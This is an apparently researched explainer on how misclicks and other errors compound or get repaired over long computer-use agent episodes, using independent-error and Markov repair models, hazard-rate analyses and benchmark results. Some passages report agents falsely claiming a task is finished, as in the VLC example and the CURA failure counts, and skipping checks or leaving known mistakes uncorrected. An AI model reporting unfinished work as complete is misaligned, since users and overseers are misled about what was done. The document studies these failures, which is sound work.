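# Recovered and compounding misclicks in long computer-use episodes

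## What is a misclick, and what can happen after one?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard actions, sometimes together with shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). People use these agents to fill in forms, update customer records and move data between programs. These jobs can take anywhere from a few actions to several hundred, and some of the clicks land in the wrong place.

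How much a misclick matters depends on whether the agent can recover from it. If every misclick ruined the task, and each click had the same chance p of landing correctly, a task with N clicks would succeed with probability p^N, which shrinks fast as N grows. If the agent notices the misclick and tries again, recovering usually takes a few extra actions.

### From screenshot to click

The agent works in a loop. Software around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model along with the user's instruction. The model decides on an action, such as clicking "Save", and then works out the target's position, say 1,210 pixels from the left edge and 640 from the top. The software clicks there, waits a moment for the screen to settle, and takes a new screenshot to start the next round.

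Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, a study of how these agents fail, write one round as

a_t ~ π(· | I, h_t, o_t, R_t)

Here π is the model and a_t is the action it produces at step t. The model receives the instruction I, a short history h_t of recent screenshots and actions, the current screenshot o_t, and any examples R_t that the software has retrieved from records of earlier runs. In this set-up it gets no other information about the computer, so it can tell whether a click worked only from the next screenshot.

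Kwak, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MEGA-GUI*, define grounding as mapping natural-language instructions to screen coordinates. For example, a model grounds "the Save button" by converting it to a pair of numbers. Knowing what to click is a separate skill, and a model can have either without the other.

A click can also miss because the page changes after the screenshot is taken. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, includes a travel booking in which a promotional pop-up keeps moving across the page. The close button is visible in the screenshot, but the pop-up moves while the model deliberates, so the click lands where the button used to be.

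### Misclicks, wrong elements and clicks that do nothing

A misclick lands somewhere other than the target the agent intended, whereas a wrong-element error lands where the agent aimed, but on a control that does the wrong thing. Choi and colleagues give an example of each. In one run, the agent clicks the thumbnail for the third page of a document when it should be working on the second, which is a wrong-element error. In another, it aims for the right menu item but clicks slightly to one side, which is a misclick. The moving pop-up also causes a misclick, even though the model's grounding was correct for the screenshot it had.

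A click with no effect differs from the other categories because it describes a result without identifying its cause. The click may have missed its target, it may have hit a greyed-out button that the agent should not have chosen, or the agent may have clicked correctly while the program was frozen.

A typical log holds coordinates and screenshots, which don't show whether an agent missed its target or chose the wrong one. If the log shows a click on Cancel, thirty pixels from Save, the agent may have aimed at Save and missed, or it may have decided to cancel. Only the agent's stated intention, usually a line of reasoning it writes before acting, can distinguish the two. Choi and colleagues label a failure as a grounding error only when the written reasoning names the correct target, and otherwise class it as a misreading of the screen or a mistake in planning. This rule is sensible, but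 it is only as reliable as the text it depends on. If an agent writes just "continue" before clicking, a reviewer has to guess which button it meant to click.

Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The weaknesses Qian lists include recordings that omit decisive visual evidence and summary scores that hide the cause of a failure. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) addresses the second weakness by dividing more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and judging each one. A single pass or fail after hundreds of steps doesn't show whether an agent typed badly or clicked badly, and developers need to know because the two problems have different remedies.

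Those cautions apply to the following counts. Choi and colleagues used a language model to label errors in runs of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The labels included a grounding error in 27.5% of tasks on OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, and in 70.0% on WebForge, a set of browser tasks whose pages are dense with small targets. On OSWorld, planning errors were far more common than grounding errors, at 82.6% of tasks, and a single run could have several labels. These percentages are per task, not per click, and the agent completed only 18.3% of the OSWorld tasks. Among the genuine failures in the audit, Qian also found more faults in planning and checking results than in carrying out actions.

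### One missed click, four outcomes

Suppose an agent has corrected some figures in a spreadsheet, which also contains notes that the user typed that morning and never saved. The agent closes the window, and a dialog appears with four buttons: Save, Save a Copy, Cancel and Don't Save. The agent tries to click Save but misses.

**Nothing happens.** The click lands on the grey background between the buttons, and the next screenshot shows the same dialog. If the agent notices this and clicks again, it loses only one round of the loop. Otherwise the task can fail, as in a run that Choi and colleagues describe. The agent had to play an online video stream in the media player VLC. It found the right dialog, missed the Play button, and treated the task as finished.

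**Something visible and reversible happens.** The click lands on Cancel. The dialog disappears, but the agent can see that the spreadsheet it meant to close is still open, with the edits intact. It closes the window again and gets the dialog back, having lost two or three actions.

**Something changes out of sight.** The click lands on Save a Copy instead of Save. The program writes the edits to a new file and closes the window, as it would after a normal save. The original file still has the old figures, and forty steps later the agent attaches it to an email. The correct figures are still in the copy, but the agent has no reason to open the folder where it would find them.

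**The misclick has an effect that can't be undone.** The click lands on Don't Save and the window closes. The agent could re-enter its own corrections, because it still has the source they came from. But the user's notes existed nowhere else, so the agent can't recover them unless the program keeps a recovery file.

The aiming error was about the same size each time, a few dozen pixels, so the harm depends far more on the layout around the target than on the size of the error. Permanent mistakes also vary in how easy they are to notice. Clicking Don't Save in this dialog permanently loses the changes, but the screen afterward looks just like it would after a successful save. A stray click on Send in a mail program is just as final, but a "message sent" banner may appear at once.

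A wrong-element error can lead to any of the same four results, but it is probably harder to catch, because an agent that chose Cancel believing it was the right button sees exactly what it expected. An agent that aimed at Save but hit Cancel expected the window to close, and can see in the next screenshot that it didn't.

### How long the episodes are

The original OSWorld gives an agent short jobs on a Linux machine, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet to another format. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, reports that most tasks need fewer than ten clicks, text entries or key presses by the shortest route, and that only about 12% need more than twenty. Agents seldom take the shortest route, and they average about 30 tool calls per task, where a tool call is one request from the model to act on the computer.

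The 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* are far longer, taking a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with roughly two minutes in the original. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, averaged 318 tool calls per task when run at its maximum thinking setting with one call per round. Episode length also depends on the agent, and the later Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190 calls under the same conditions.

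Some agents can also send several actions in one batch before they look at the screen again. With batching, Opus 4.7 made 597 calls per task in about 161 rounds, or nearly four actions per round. In the spreadsheet example, an agent that misses Save at the start of a batch may type into whatever window was underneath before it sees that the click missed.

Many of these calls are not clicks. Across the models whose behaviour *OSWORLD 2.0* analyses, clicks made up 27.4% of actions, terminal commands 24.7%, keyboard shortcuts 14.0% and waiting 13.9%. If Opus 4.7 clicked at the same rate, its average episode of 318 calls would contain about 87 clicks. This estimate is rough because it applies an average over several models to one of them, but it suggests that each task has dozens of chances to misclick, fewer than its number of tool calls.

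### How often a single click misses

Researchers test grounding separately from the rest of the loop. They show a model one screenshot and one instruction, ask for a point, and count a hit if the point falls inside the target. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and Lin, 2025) is a demanding version of this test, with 1,581 tasks on high-resolution screens from specialist software such as SolidWorks, MATLAB and Stata. Kwak and colleagues point out that a target on these screens can fill less than 0.1% of the area. On a 4K display, which is 3,840 pixels across, 0.1% of the area is a square about 90 pixels wide.

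*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 92.7% on this test without additional tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3%, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%. So a leading model misses about one target in fourteen on a hard test.

That one in fourteen can't be applied to a long episode, because ScreenSpot-Pro consists of difficult targets by design and accuracy depends heavily on the target. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method for guiding a model to inspect the relevant parts of a screenshot. Applied to the same model, Qwen3-VL, the method reached 68.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 94.3% on ScreenSpot-v2, which has lower-resolution screens. Changing only the test therefore cut the miss rate from 31.3% to 5.7%. Even within ScreenSpot-Pro, the method found 67.9% of icons in office programs but only 40.6% in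 computer-aided design software. A labelled Save button in an ordinary dialog is closer to the easy end of that range.

Unlike a model under test, an agent at work can also avoid a difficult target, for example by pressing Ctrl+S instead of looking for the Save button. In the VLC case, an agent recovered by pressing Ctrl+N, which reopened the dialog directly. It had examples of past recoveries to draw on. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the original OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts and terminal commands can replace much of the clicking in another 30%.

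The test's score also mixes misclicks with wrong-element errors, because a model that misunderstands the instruction and points at the wrong icon fails in the same way as one that points just beside the right icon. Results from Kwak and colleagues suggest how common wrong-element errors can be. They added a step to their system that rewrote vague instructions as explicit ones, for example by naming the colour and position of a button. Making the target clearer in this way raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on ScreenSpot-Pro and by 9.6 on OSWorld-G, a grounding test with everyday desktop screens.

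Other differences make real tasks harder for the agent. Real tasks can involve moving pop-ups and half-loaded pages, which a still screenshot doesn't have. A real task may also require clicking the same tiny toolbar icon twenty times, and a model that misses it once is likely to have trouble with it again, so the misses in an episode can cluster around a few awkward controls.

Ordinary benchmark scores do not show whether an agent misclicked and recovered. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld checks the state of the machine at the end of the task, not the steps in between. An agent that misses Save three times and hits it on the fourth try gets the same score as one that hits it the first time.

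## What does the independent-error model predict, and how does recovery change it?

The independent-error model calculates the chance of completing a task by multiplying the chances of success at each step. If each step succeeds with probability p, the result is p × p for two steps and p^N for N steps. This assumes that p is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the task. The model therefore does not account for an agent that misses Save three times and hits it on the fourth try.

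With p = 0.99, an agent would complete 74% of tasks that take 30 steps, which is about the average length of a run on the original OSWorld. Its success rate would fall below half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. Over 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agent would complete about 4% of tasks. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to p = 0.999, would raise that to about 73%. To complete half of the tasks at that length, it would need a p of about 0.9978, or one error in roughly 460 steps. These percentages are illustrations calculated from chosen values of p, not results from running an agent.

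The result also depends on what counts as a step. If about 87 of the 318 calls are clicks, and only clicks can go wrong, then p = 0.99 gives a 42% chance of success instead of 4%. The agent may also have made more calls than the task needed. Wang and colleagues separate the required length of a task from its realised length, because repeated failures can stretch twenty necessary operations to eighty. The formula p^80 would require all eighty to succeed, although many of them happened only because something went wrong and the agent carried on.

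### Equal error rates, independence and no repair

The model rests on three assumptions: equal error rates, independence between steps, and no repair.

Equal error rates are unrealistic because an episode mixes large labelled buttons with tiny icons. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time on each of 29 steps in a 30-step task, but hits one awkward icon only half the time. It then completes the task 37% of the time, compared with 74% if all thirty steps had a 99% success rate. Using the average success rate of 97.4% for every step overestimates task success at about 45% (0.974^30).

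Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Kairos*, used a product of unequal rates to explain why phone agents that get most steps right still fail most tasks. They gave several agents 350 difficult instructions. One of the agents, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, chose the correct action at 59% of steps but completed only 17% of tasks. To explain the gap, they wrote the success rate of a task with k steps as

TSR = SR_1 × SR_2 × … × SR_k

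where SR_j is the chance of getting step j right. They drew each SR_j at random from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers between 0 and 1. For an agent working alone they chose a widely spread curve, to represent hard steps mixed with easy ones. For an agent with human help at every step they chose a curve close to 1. Averaged over many simulated tasks, the unaided agent's success rate came out near zero, while the assisted agent's was above 60%. So did that of OS-Kairos, their own agent, which asks for help only when its confidence is low.

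The simulation shows that multiplying moderate step success rates together can give a very low task success rate. It can't show that real failures arise this way, because the researchers chose the curves. When the draws are independent, the average task success is the average step success raised to the power k, so a wider curve with the same average only makes individual tasks vary more around that result.

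Cheng and colleagues' scoring of real agents also ruled out repair. A task counted as a success only if every step matched a reference sequence, so an agent that missed a button and then hit it would still fail. Even under that rule, p^N underestimates how often two of the agents completed tasks. In the main test, where sequences average about five steps, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B got 61% of steps right. At that length p^N predicts about 9% of tasks completed, but the agent completed 14%. The general-purpose model GPT-4o got 76% of steps right, which predicts 26%, and it completed 39%. Since repair couldn't count, the difference probably comes from errors clustering in certain tasks and from variation in task length.

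Errors that bunch together are not independent, and it is easy to mistake the direction of their effect on success. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue that errors are positively correlated because a confused agent tends to stay confused, and they expect this to make reliability fall faster as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues write that dependence can push success well above or well below the p^N that independence predicts.

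When the success rate per step varies between runs but stays fixed within each run, an agent completes more long tasks than the independent-error model predicts from its average rate. Suppose that half of an agent's runs involve only easy screens and never go wrong, while in the other half each step succeeds 98% of the time. The average over all steps is still 99%, but over 318 steps the agent completes about 50% of its tasks instead of the predicted 4%, because the errors all fall in runs that were likely to fail anyway. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which applies classical reliability mathematics to AI agents, proves that hidden variation shared by repeated attempts at a task raises the chance that all of them succeed above the product of their individual success rates, and the same algebra applies to steps.

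Khanal and colleagues are right if confusion adds errors rather than only clustering them. But in a model without recovery, errors after the first don't matter because the run has already failed. They matter once the agent can recover. Wang and colleagues cite an example from SWE-agent, a coding agent. When it ran on GPT-4, 90.5% of its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after one edit had failed. Some of that drop may reflect harder files.

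### A model with repair

To allow for repair, Wang and colleagues use a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. A run is clean, contaminated (an error has occurred but hasn't yet ruined the task) or irreversibly failed. At each step it moves between these states with the following probabilities.

| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
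| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

q is the error rate, r is the chance per step that the agent repairs an existing error, and b is the chance per step that the error becomes fatal. Raising this matrix to the Nth power gives the chance of being in each state after N steps. If r = 0 and b = 1, every error becomes fatal one step later, and the chain is almost the same as the independent-error model with p = 1 − q.

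Wang and colleagues set q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 and vary r. With no repair, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, compared with about 60% when r = 0.25. They label these results as computed illustrations. The two middle rows below are also computed illustrations, which come from putting other values of r into their matrix.

| Repair rate r | Share of errors that become fatal | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
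|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 64% | 58% |

The last two columns differ because a contaminated run still counts as surviving. In the top row, more than half of the surviving runs contain an uncorrected error. If the task ends then, the agent may hand over a spreadsheet with the old figures. The clean column is the better guide for a user who needs the finished work to be right.

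### Why the fatal share matters as much as the error rate

A short approximation explains the table. Once a run is contaminated, each step brings repair with probability r, failure with probability b, or no change. The chance that failure comes before repair is therefore

b + (1 − r − b)b + (1 − r − b)²b + … = b/(r + b)

The first term is failure on the next step, the second is one step of no change followed by failure, and so on. If errors are rare, the run spends nearly all its time clean and picks up new errors at a rate of about q per step. Multiplying the two gives

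failures per step ≈ q·b/(r + b)

With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.25, one error in six becomes fatal, so the failure rate is about 0.005 per step. The effective per-step reliability, the probability that a step leaves no lasting damage after detection and repair, is then about 0.995, although only 97% of steps from a clean state are free of error. Over 100 steps, this gives 0.995^100, or 61%, close to the exact 64%. The approximation is slightly low because it ignores the time a run spends contaminated, when the chain allows no new error to begin.

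Halving the error rate and halving the fatal share reduce failures by the same amount. This agent could achieve that reduction by missing 1.5% of the time instead of 3%, or by raising r from 0.25 to 0.55. Checking each action is one way to raise r, although checkers miss some errors and flag some correct actions. Recovery also depends on the software, since an undo command lets the agent repair an error and a recycle bin keeps a deletion from being final.

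Even with recovery at r = 0.25, only about 23% of runs in the chain survive 318 steps. To have a 50% chance of surviving at the same 3% error rate, the agent could let only about 7% of its errors become fatal. At b = 0.05, that requires a repair rate of roughly 0.64 per step.

### What r and b mean for a single missed click

The four outcomes of missing Save in the spreadsheet dialog correspond to very different values of r and b.

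When the click lands on the grey background, r should be high, because one more click may be enough. The value of b is low but not zero, because the agent can wrongly treat the task as finished, as in the VLC example.

A mistaken click on Cancel should also have a high r, though somewhat lower per step because repair takes more actions. The situation worsens little before the repair, so b stays small unless the agent starts typing into a window it expected to be closed.

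After a click on Save a Copy, r is close to zero because the agent sees no sign of the error. Until the agent emails the old figures, b is also close to zero. But if r is zero, b/(r + b) is 1 for any positive b, so the error always becomes fatal if the task goes on long enough. The delay helps only if somebody finds the mistake in that time.

Clicking Don't Save destroys the user's unsaved notes, so r = 0 and b = 1. The chain has no direct transition from clean to failed, so the run spends one step in the contaminated state, where no repair is possible.

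One pair of values for r and b therefore describes a mixture of errors badly. A better estimate works out the failure rate for each outcome and adds them up:

failures per step ≈ q_1·b_1/(r_1 + b_1) + q_2·b_2/(r_2 + b_2) + …

Irreversible errors, such as clicking Don't Save, limit what repair can achieve. Suppose again that 3% of steps go wrong, and that one error in twenty can't be undone. Even if the agent repairs all the others, it has a 0.15% chance of a fatal error at each step and completes 318 steps without one only 62% of the time. To do better, it would have to make fewer irreversible errors.

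### When repair uses up the step budget

Repair takes steps, and the chain has no limit on how many steps a run can take, whereas real runs usually have one. On OSWORLD 2.0, for instance, agents are limited to 150, 300 or 500 steps.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, measured how many steps successful recoveries take. They ran eleven models on 169 phone tasks and counted the steps between leaving a valid route through the app and returning to it. The averages ranged from about 1.4 to 2.3 steps, depending on the model and on how detailed the instructions were. These averages probably understate how long recovery takes, because the researchers stopped each run after 15 actions, which gave slow recoveries little chance to finish.

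Even short repairs can push a run past a tight step limit. For example, a task might need 90 productive actions under a limit of 100 steps. The agent goes off course after 3% of those actions, and at each later step it has a 30% chance of getting back. No error is fatal in itself, so b = 0. The agent goes off course 2.7 times on average and needs about 3.3 steps to return each time, so the average run takes 99 steps. That is under the limit, but about 35% of runs still run out of steps because they have more errors or slower repairs than average. With a limit of 110, only about 7% do.

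Errors near the end of a run are the most exposed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a formula for the chance that a process reaches success within d steps when it could also end in failure. Applied to a contaminated run, it becomes

chance of repair within d steps = r/(r + b) × (1 − (1 − r − b)^d)

The first factor is the chance that repair comes before failure, and the second is the chance that repair or failure happens within the remaining steps. With r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, an agent with unlimited steps repairs 83% of its errors. With three steps left, it repairs 55%, and it still needs steps to finish the task afterwards.

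A constant r also assumes that the tenth attempt at repair is as likely to work as the first. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes a run in which this was false. GTA1, an open-source agent that uses separate models for planning and grounding, was given the task of making Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The planning model correctly chose the list of search engines, but the grounding model kept returning points near the tab bar. The planning model detected that the screen had not changed and issued the same click instruction again. One loop took 18 steps and 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Ten loops wasted 72 steps in total, and the run hit its 100-step limit.

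The agent had noticed the problem, but that was not enough to make r high. A retry helps when it differs from the last attempt, for example when the agent zooms in or uses a keyboard shortcut. Abhyankar and colleagues found that in GTA1's failed runs of more than 50 steps, the agent recovered from grounding loops 54% of the time, abandoned its approach 37% of the time, and reached the step limit in the remaining 9%.

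Stronger agents run out of steps less often. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) tested different models on the same interface, CUA Driver, and counted the tasks that reached a 100-step limit: 148 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 29 per run for GPT-5.4, 27 for Grok 4.7 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. *CURA* (2026), a study of warning systems for computer-use agents, found a similar contrast. Of its main agent's 71 failures, 64 ended with the agent claiming to have finished and six with the budget running out. A weaker agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs.

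A larger step budget may therefore do little for an agent that stops early. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the OSWORLD 2.0 tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Every model examined in that benchmark spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair. The benchmark's analysis of failed runs suggests that this share was low because agents skipped checks and left their mistakes in place, rather than because there was little to fix.

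## Do success rates on long tasks fall as the model predicts?

If every step carries the same risk of failure, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of completing it. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of its four-hour tasks. Most of the data on this prediction comes from agents that write code and call tools, not from agents that click. In much of it, task length is the time a person would need rather than the number of steps the agent takes.

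### The half-life proposal

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that nothing has failed yet. In the independent-error model, it is 1 − p at every step. A constant hazard rate produces the same curve as radioactive decay, so an agent would have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents behave roughly like this. The data came from METR, a research organisation that had measured how long people took over 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and how often various agents completed them. If T is an agent's half-life in minutes of human working time, its success rate on a task of t minutes is

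S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Under the model, an agent should have an 80% success rate on tasks about a third as long as its half-life (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the early-2025 data, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of those lengths is about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Exponential curves also fitted the results of six agents about as well as METR's curves, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two.

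People did better than a constant hazard rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at twelve hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. Another explanation Ord gives is that the human curve pools people of different ability.

A model in which agents often recover from mistakes also produces a nearly exponential curve. This makes it doubtful that the exponential fit is a sign that agents are not very good at recovering, as Ord took it to be. In the chain of clean, contaminated and failed runs, the failure rate becomes nearly constant after the first few steps. With a 3% chance of an error per step, a 25% chance per step of repairing it and a 5% chance per step that it becomes fatal, the half-life is about 150 steps, compared with 23 if every error were immediately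 fatal.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the claim of a constant rate and concluded that hazard rates fall as a task goes on. The revision followed analyses that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if κ = 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. In one of these analyses, Fergus Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a κ of about 0.82.

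If the hazard rate fell over a long computer-use episode, an agent that had survived 200 steps would be less likely to fail on the next step than it was at the start. Calculating p^N from its early steps would therefore underestimate its chance of completing the episode.

### How uneven tasks imitate a falling hazard rate

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show what happens within a task. Each point comes from a different set of tasks, and those tasks differ in difficulty as well as length.

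Suppose half of an agent's tasks involve awkward screens, where its half-life is 10 steps, and the other half involve easy screens, where its half-life is 100 steps. Within each group, every step is equally risky.

| Steps in task | Hard tasks completed | Easy tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent failure rate per step since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 93% | 72% | 3.3% |
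| 20 | 25% | 87% | 56% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 3% | 71% | 37% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 200 | almost 0% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.7% |

The apparent failure rate drops almost fivefold, although no task gets safer as it goes on. No hard tasks remain among the successes by about step 50, so the apparent rate is then the easy tasks' rate of 0.7%.

Ord described this effect in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao derives an exact version for a standard family of models in which tasks differ in difficulty. If the curve across tasks has a Weibull shape of κ, the shape within each task can be any value from κ upwards. A fitted κ of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply within every task. Measuring the same curve more precisely would not narrow this range.

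### Running the same task again

Running each task more than once can show whether the tasks differ in difficulty. In the example above, the agent completes 25% of its 100-step tasks. If all of those tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed about 6% of the time (0.25²). But half the tasks are easy, and each of those has a 25% chance of two successes, so both runs succeed 12.5% of the time.

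That 12.5% is also the success rate for a single run at 200 steps. Zhao turns this match into a test. Let Z be the difficulty of a particular task and k the shape of the hazard rate within it, so that the chance of success is

P = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Two independent runs both succeed with probability

P² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k)

which equals the chance of a single success on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard rate, k = 1, and two successes on a task are as likely as one success on a task twice as long. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the matching task is more than twice as long. If it rises, the matching task is less than twice as long. The spread of difficulty drops out of the comparison, provided that it is the same for short and long tasks.

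Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. In the older release, the estimates suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models, even when the comparison used only runs launched at different times. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where the estimates suggested a rising rate for three of the five leading models with enough data, but for none of the ten leading models when the analysis kept only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated.

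Zhao also cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that indicates the size of the effect. At a constant hazard rate, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be four times shorter than the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. In METR's data, it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

Reading this as a hazard rate that rises within a task requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a four-hour task. METR never observed the same task at several lengths, so this can't be checked with its data. Longer tasks may instead be harder per minute of human time. These data therefore don't support Ord's 2026 revision, but the case for the opposite conclusion is also weak. Zhao proposes repeatedly running nested portions of the same task, with some errors inserted deliberately, to separate the effects of uneven difficulty,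 compounding errors, and recovery.

### Failures cluster by task

The evidence for uneven difficulty is much stronger. In 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, whereas about 60% would be expected if outcomes were independent.

The same comparison is possible with Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical work that agents do by calling tools. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. About 24% of runs in the complete sets of three succeeded. The right-hand column shows the results expected if every run had a 24% chance of success.

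| Result of three runs | Observed | Expected at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Some succeed | 22.5% | 54% |
| All fail | 65.0% | 45% |

Triple successes are nearly ten times as common as they would be if all tasks were equally difficult. Some of this excess comes from pooling strong models with weak ones, so the table overstates how much task difficulty varies for any single model.

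For agents that operate a screen, OSWORLD 2.0 offers a cruder check. Epoch AI says each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints on average, and an agent fully completes a task only if it passes all of them. According to Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the checkpoint credit in the best of the benchmark authors' own runs. If it passed each checkpoint independently at that rate, it would fully complete about one task in eleven million, but it completed 20.6% of them.

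Checkpoints are different from steps, and a single wrong figure can fail several checkpoints at once, so their failures shouldn't be expected to be independent. Still, the gap is large enough to show that screen-operating agents' failures cluster. A form that an agent has failed is probably hard for that agent, so rerunning it may not help.

### Do errors cause more errors?

If one error makes the next more likely, success on long tasks falls, and this drop can cancel out the effect of uneven difficulty on a success curve.

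Khanal and colleagues report that success falls faster than p^N predicts. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, grouped by how long the work would take a person. Their test treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. Mistral Nemo, a small model, completed 53.5% of short tasks, so it should have completed about 29% of medium ones (0.535²), but it completed 12.1%.

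Their full results are more mixed than that example. By the same rule, six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long tasks. Average success was also slightly higher on the longest tasks (52.1%) than on the long ones (50.5%). The time a person takes is a poor measure of task length here. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a coding task of the same duration needs 15 to 25.

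The paper also cites early failures as evidence that errors persist. GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish even the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of the longest ones. But the first subtask of a two-hour job may be harder than the first subtask of a five-minute job. The test software also stopped any run that repeated the same call three times within six steps, so an agent stuck in a loop had little time to recover.

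Lee avoids the problem of unequal tasks by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee defines a task's usual tools as those that appear in more than half of its successful runs. After a call to a tool outside this set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, which more than doubled the ordinary rate. The effect was stronger in runs that went on to fail.

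Successful and failed runs used the usual tools to about the same extent through the first half of the run, and a gap became detectable only at the three-quarter mark. Lee concludes that agents drift away from a working approach gradually instead of making one decisive mistake. Lee estimates from the logs that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by that mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 points.

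However, using an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that opens an unfamiliar program will normally make several calls to it in a row, which would produce some of the 22.7 points even if the agent weren't confused. Late in a run, errors may also lead to unusual calls rather than result from them, because an agent that can tell its usual tools aren't working has good reason to try others. Lee's comparison rules out differences in task difficulty as the explanation, but not an earlier error that caused both the unusual calls and the failure.

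Neither study involves clicking. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents on 100 repetitive tasks of roughly 50 to 200 steps, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report. In these tasks, one error can cause others in the document. An amount in the wrong field can displace a later entry, and any wrong amount makes the total wrong.

Wu and colleagues tried splitting the work among separate agents directed by a coordinating program. This did not solve the problem, because mistakes by earlier agents still affected later ones. The result separates two ways an error can cause others: a model may make worse decisions when its history contains its own mistakes, or a mistake may leave the computer in a state that misleads whichever agent works on it next. Clearing the agent's history could help with the first, but it would not correct a wrong amount already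 entered in a form.

An error can also ruin a long task without causing any others if the agent doesn't correct it. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of text-based and tool-using agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Because the sample contains no successful runs, these figures can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

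### What current scores imply about a single step

The independent-error model also works in reverse. If an agent completes a share S of its tasks and each takes N steps, then its effective per-step reliability is

p = S^(1/N)

In late November 2026, the highest full-completion rate Steel.dev listed for OSWORLD 2.0 was 41.7%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second at 32.0%. Steel.dev lists only partial scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (72.6%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (69.2%). These include credit for unfinished work, so they can't be used in the formula.

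| Model | Tasks fully completed | Calls per task | Implied reliability per call | Calls per fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 318, measured | 0.994 | about 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 190, measured | 0.991 | about 110 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 318, assumed | 0.996 | about 280 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 318, assumed | 0.997 | about 360 |

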